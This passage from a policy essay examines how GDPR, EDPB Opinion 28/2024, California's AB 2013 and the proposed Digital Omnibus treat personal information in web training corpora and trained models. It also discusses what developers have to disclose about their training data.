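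Hong and colleagues draw on two ideas from privacy scholarship to explain why published information can still raise privacy concerns. One is "contextual integrity", which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The high school student who spoke to a reporter about a queer event agreed to appear in an article, not in a training set. The other is "practical obscurity". Facts scattered over many obscure pages are hard to find, and a corpus gathers them in one place.

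The reply is persuasive for authors' names and business contact details, which people publish so that strangers can use them. It fails for leaked identity documents, facts posted by someone else, and pages that their owners have since removed. It also concerns the model more than the corpus, which people can search directly if it is openly released. Under the GDPR, a low rate of harm helps a developer in the balancing of interests but doesn't exempt the developer from the law.

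### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal information are not always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. Deleting the corpus after training therefore does not guarantee that the model itself contains no personal information.

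A model is anonymous only if two probabilities are both insignificant: that someone could extract the personal information of people in the training data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The board lists the kinds of evidence that authorities can examine:

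- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it filtered or pseudonymised the data before training
- training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy
- measures that stop the model from giving out personal information
- tests against known attacks, including extraction and attempts to find out whether a person's data was in the training set
- records of all this, including any impact assessment

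If the records don't show that the measures worked, an authority can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The board doesn't say what percentage would be insignificant, so the choice of test matters a great deal. GPT-J-6B would have trouble qualifying as anonymous, since it produced hundreds of real email addresses when prompted with a blank email header. Google's 50-token test of Gemma 3 is weak evidence of anonymity because it would miss an email address on its own. A test of anonymity should look directly for personal details.

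According to the board, the GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful. If the model isn't anonymous, unlawful training can affect whether its later use is lawful. The opinion doesn't analyse the special categories of personal data, which raise the hardest question about web corpora.

### What developers have to disclose

The GDPR normally requires an organisation to tell people that it holds their information. If this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the organisation can publish a notice instead. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION published a notice that broadly described its processing and gave an email address for removal requests. Two newer laws require developers to publish information about their training data.

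| | EU template for training summaries | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | January 2026 |
| Applies to | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians |
| Amount of training data | A broad range for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges |
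| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content | A general description of sources or owners |
| Personal information | No count required | Whether the datasets include any |

Both laws therefore require developers to give a figure for the size of their training data, but not for the amount of personal information in it. In the EU template's section on removing illegal content, developers can describe their methods without saying how well those methods work.

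California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, as defined in the state's privacy law. That definition exempts publicly available information, so two developers using the same Common Crawl pages could give different answers if they interpret the exemption differently. Almost any web corpus contains some personal information that isn't exempt, so an accurate "yes" does little to distinguish one corpus from another.

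The EU's list of domains may be more useful to an auditor, who could look for phone directories or CV-hosting sites and sample their pages. But it leaves out smaller sites, such as personal blogs, which probably contain a lot of the sensitive material. Neither law covers a group that publishes a corpus but doesn't offer a model.

Some developers of open corpora such as Dolma disclose more than the law requires. A useful disclosure would give the expected count for each type of personal information, the precision and recall used to calculate it, and the number of documents that people read.

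### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The package has since split in two. The part on the AI Act received final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) and took effect in July. The part that amends the GDPR is not yet law.

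In a draft of 15 April, member states opposed an article that would let developers rely on legitimate interests for AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They accepted a version of that article in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and that negotiations on the final text can start only then. On 19 November, a coalition of campaign groups urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

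Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under the October text, developers could use personal information to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people could object. Training data could contain special-category information only as a residue that the developer hadn't set out to collect. A developer who found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

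The privacy campaign group noyb reads the text very differently, arguing in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail, with no real safeguards. Cornelißen says that the balancing of interests would remain, because it is part of the GDPR provision that the new article refers to. Evidence about how much personal information a corpus contains would then still count in the balance, whereas on noyb's reading it would hardly matter for ordinary personal information. noyb and Rudl also seem to disagree about Germany, which noyb lists among the supporters but which Rudl says voted against the package. Both could be right, since the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookies and trade secrets rather than AI training.

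The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that member states kept the existing definition and added a rule that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A web corpus with masked names is unlikely to qualify, because a recipient can often find the original page by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, who warns that attempts to revive the narrower definition continue.

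Under the October text's provisions on special categories, a developer who claims that health information is only a residue in its corpus would have a stronger case with a sound estimate that it appears in, say, 0.1% of documents. But the developer would have to delete or contain every case it found while making the estimate, which would create an incentive not to look. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to search a random sample and publish the result.
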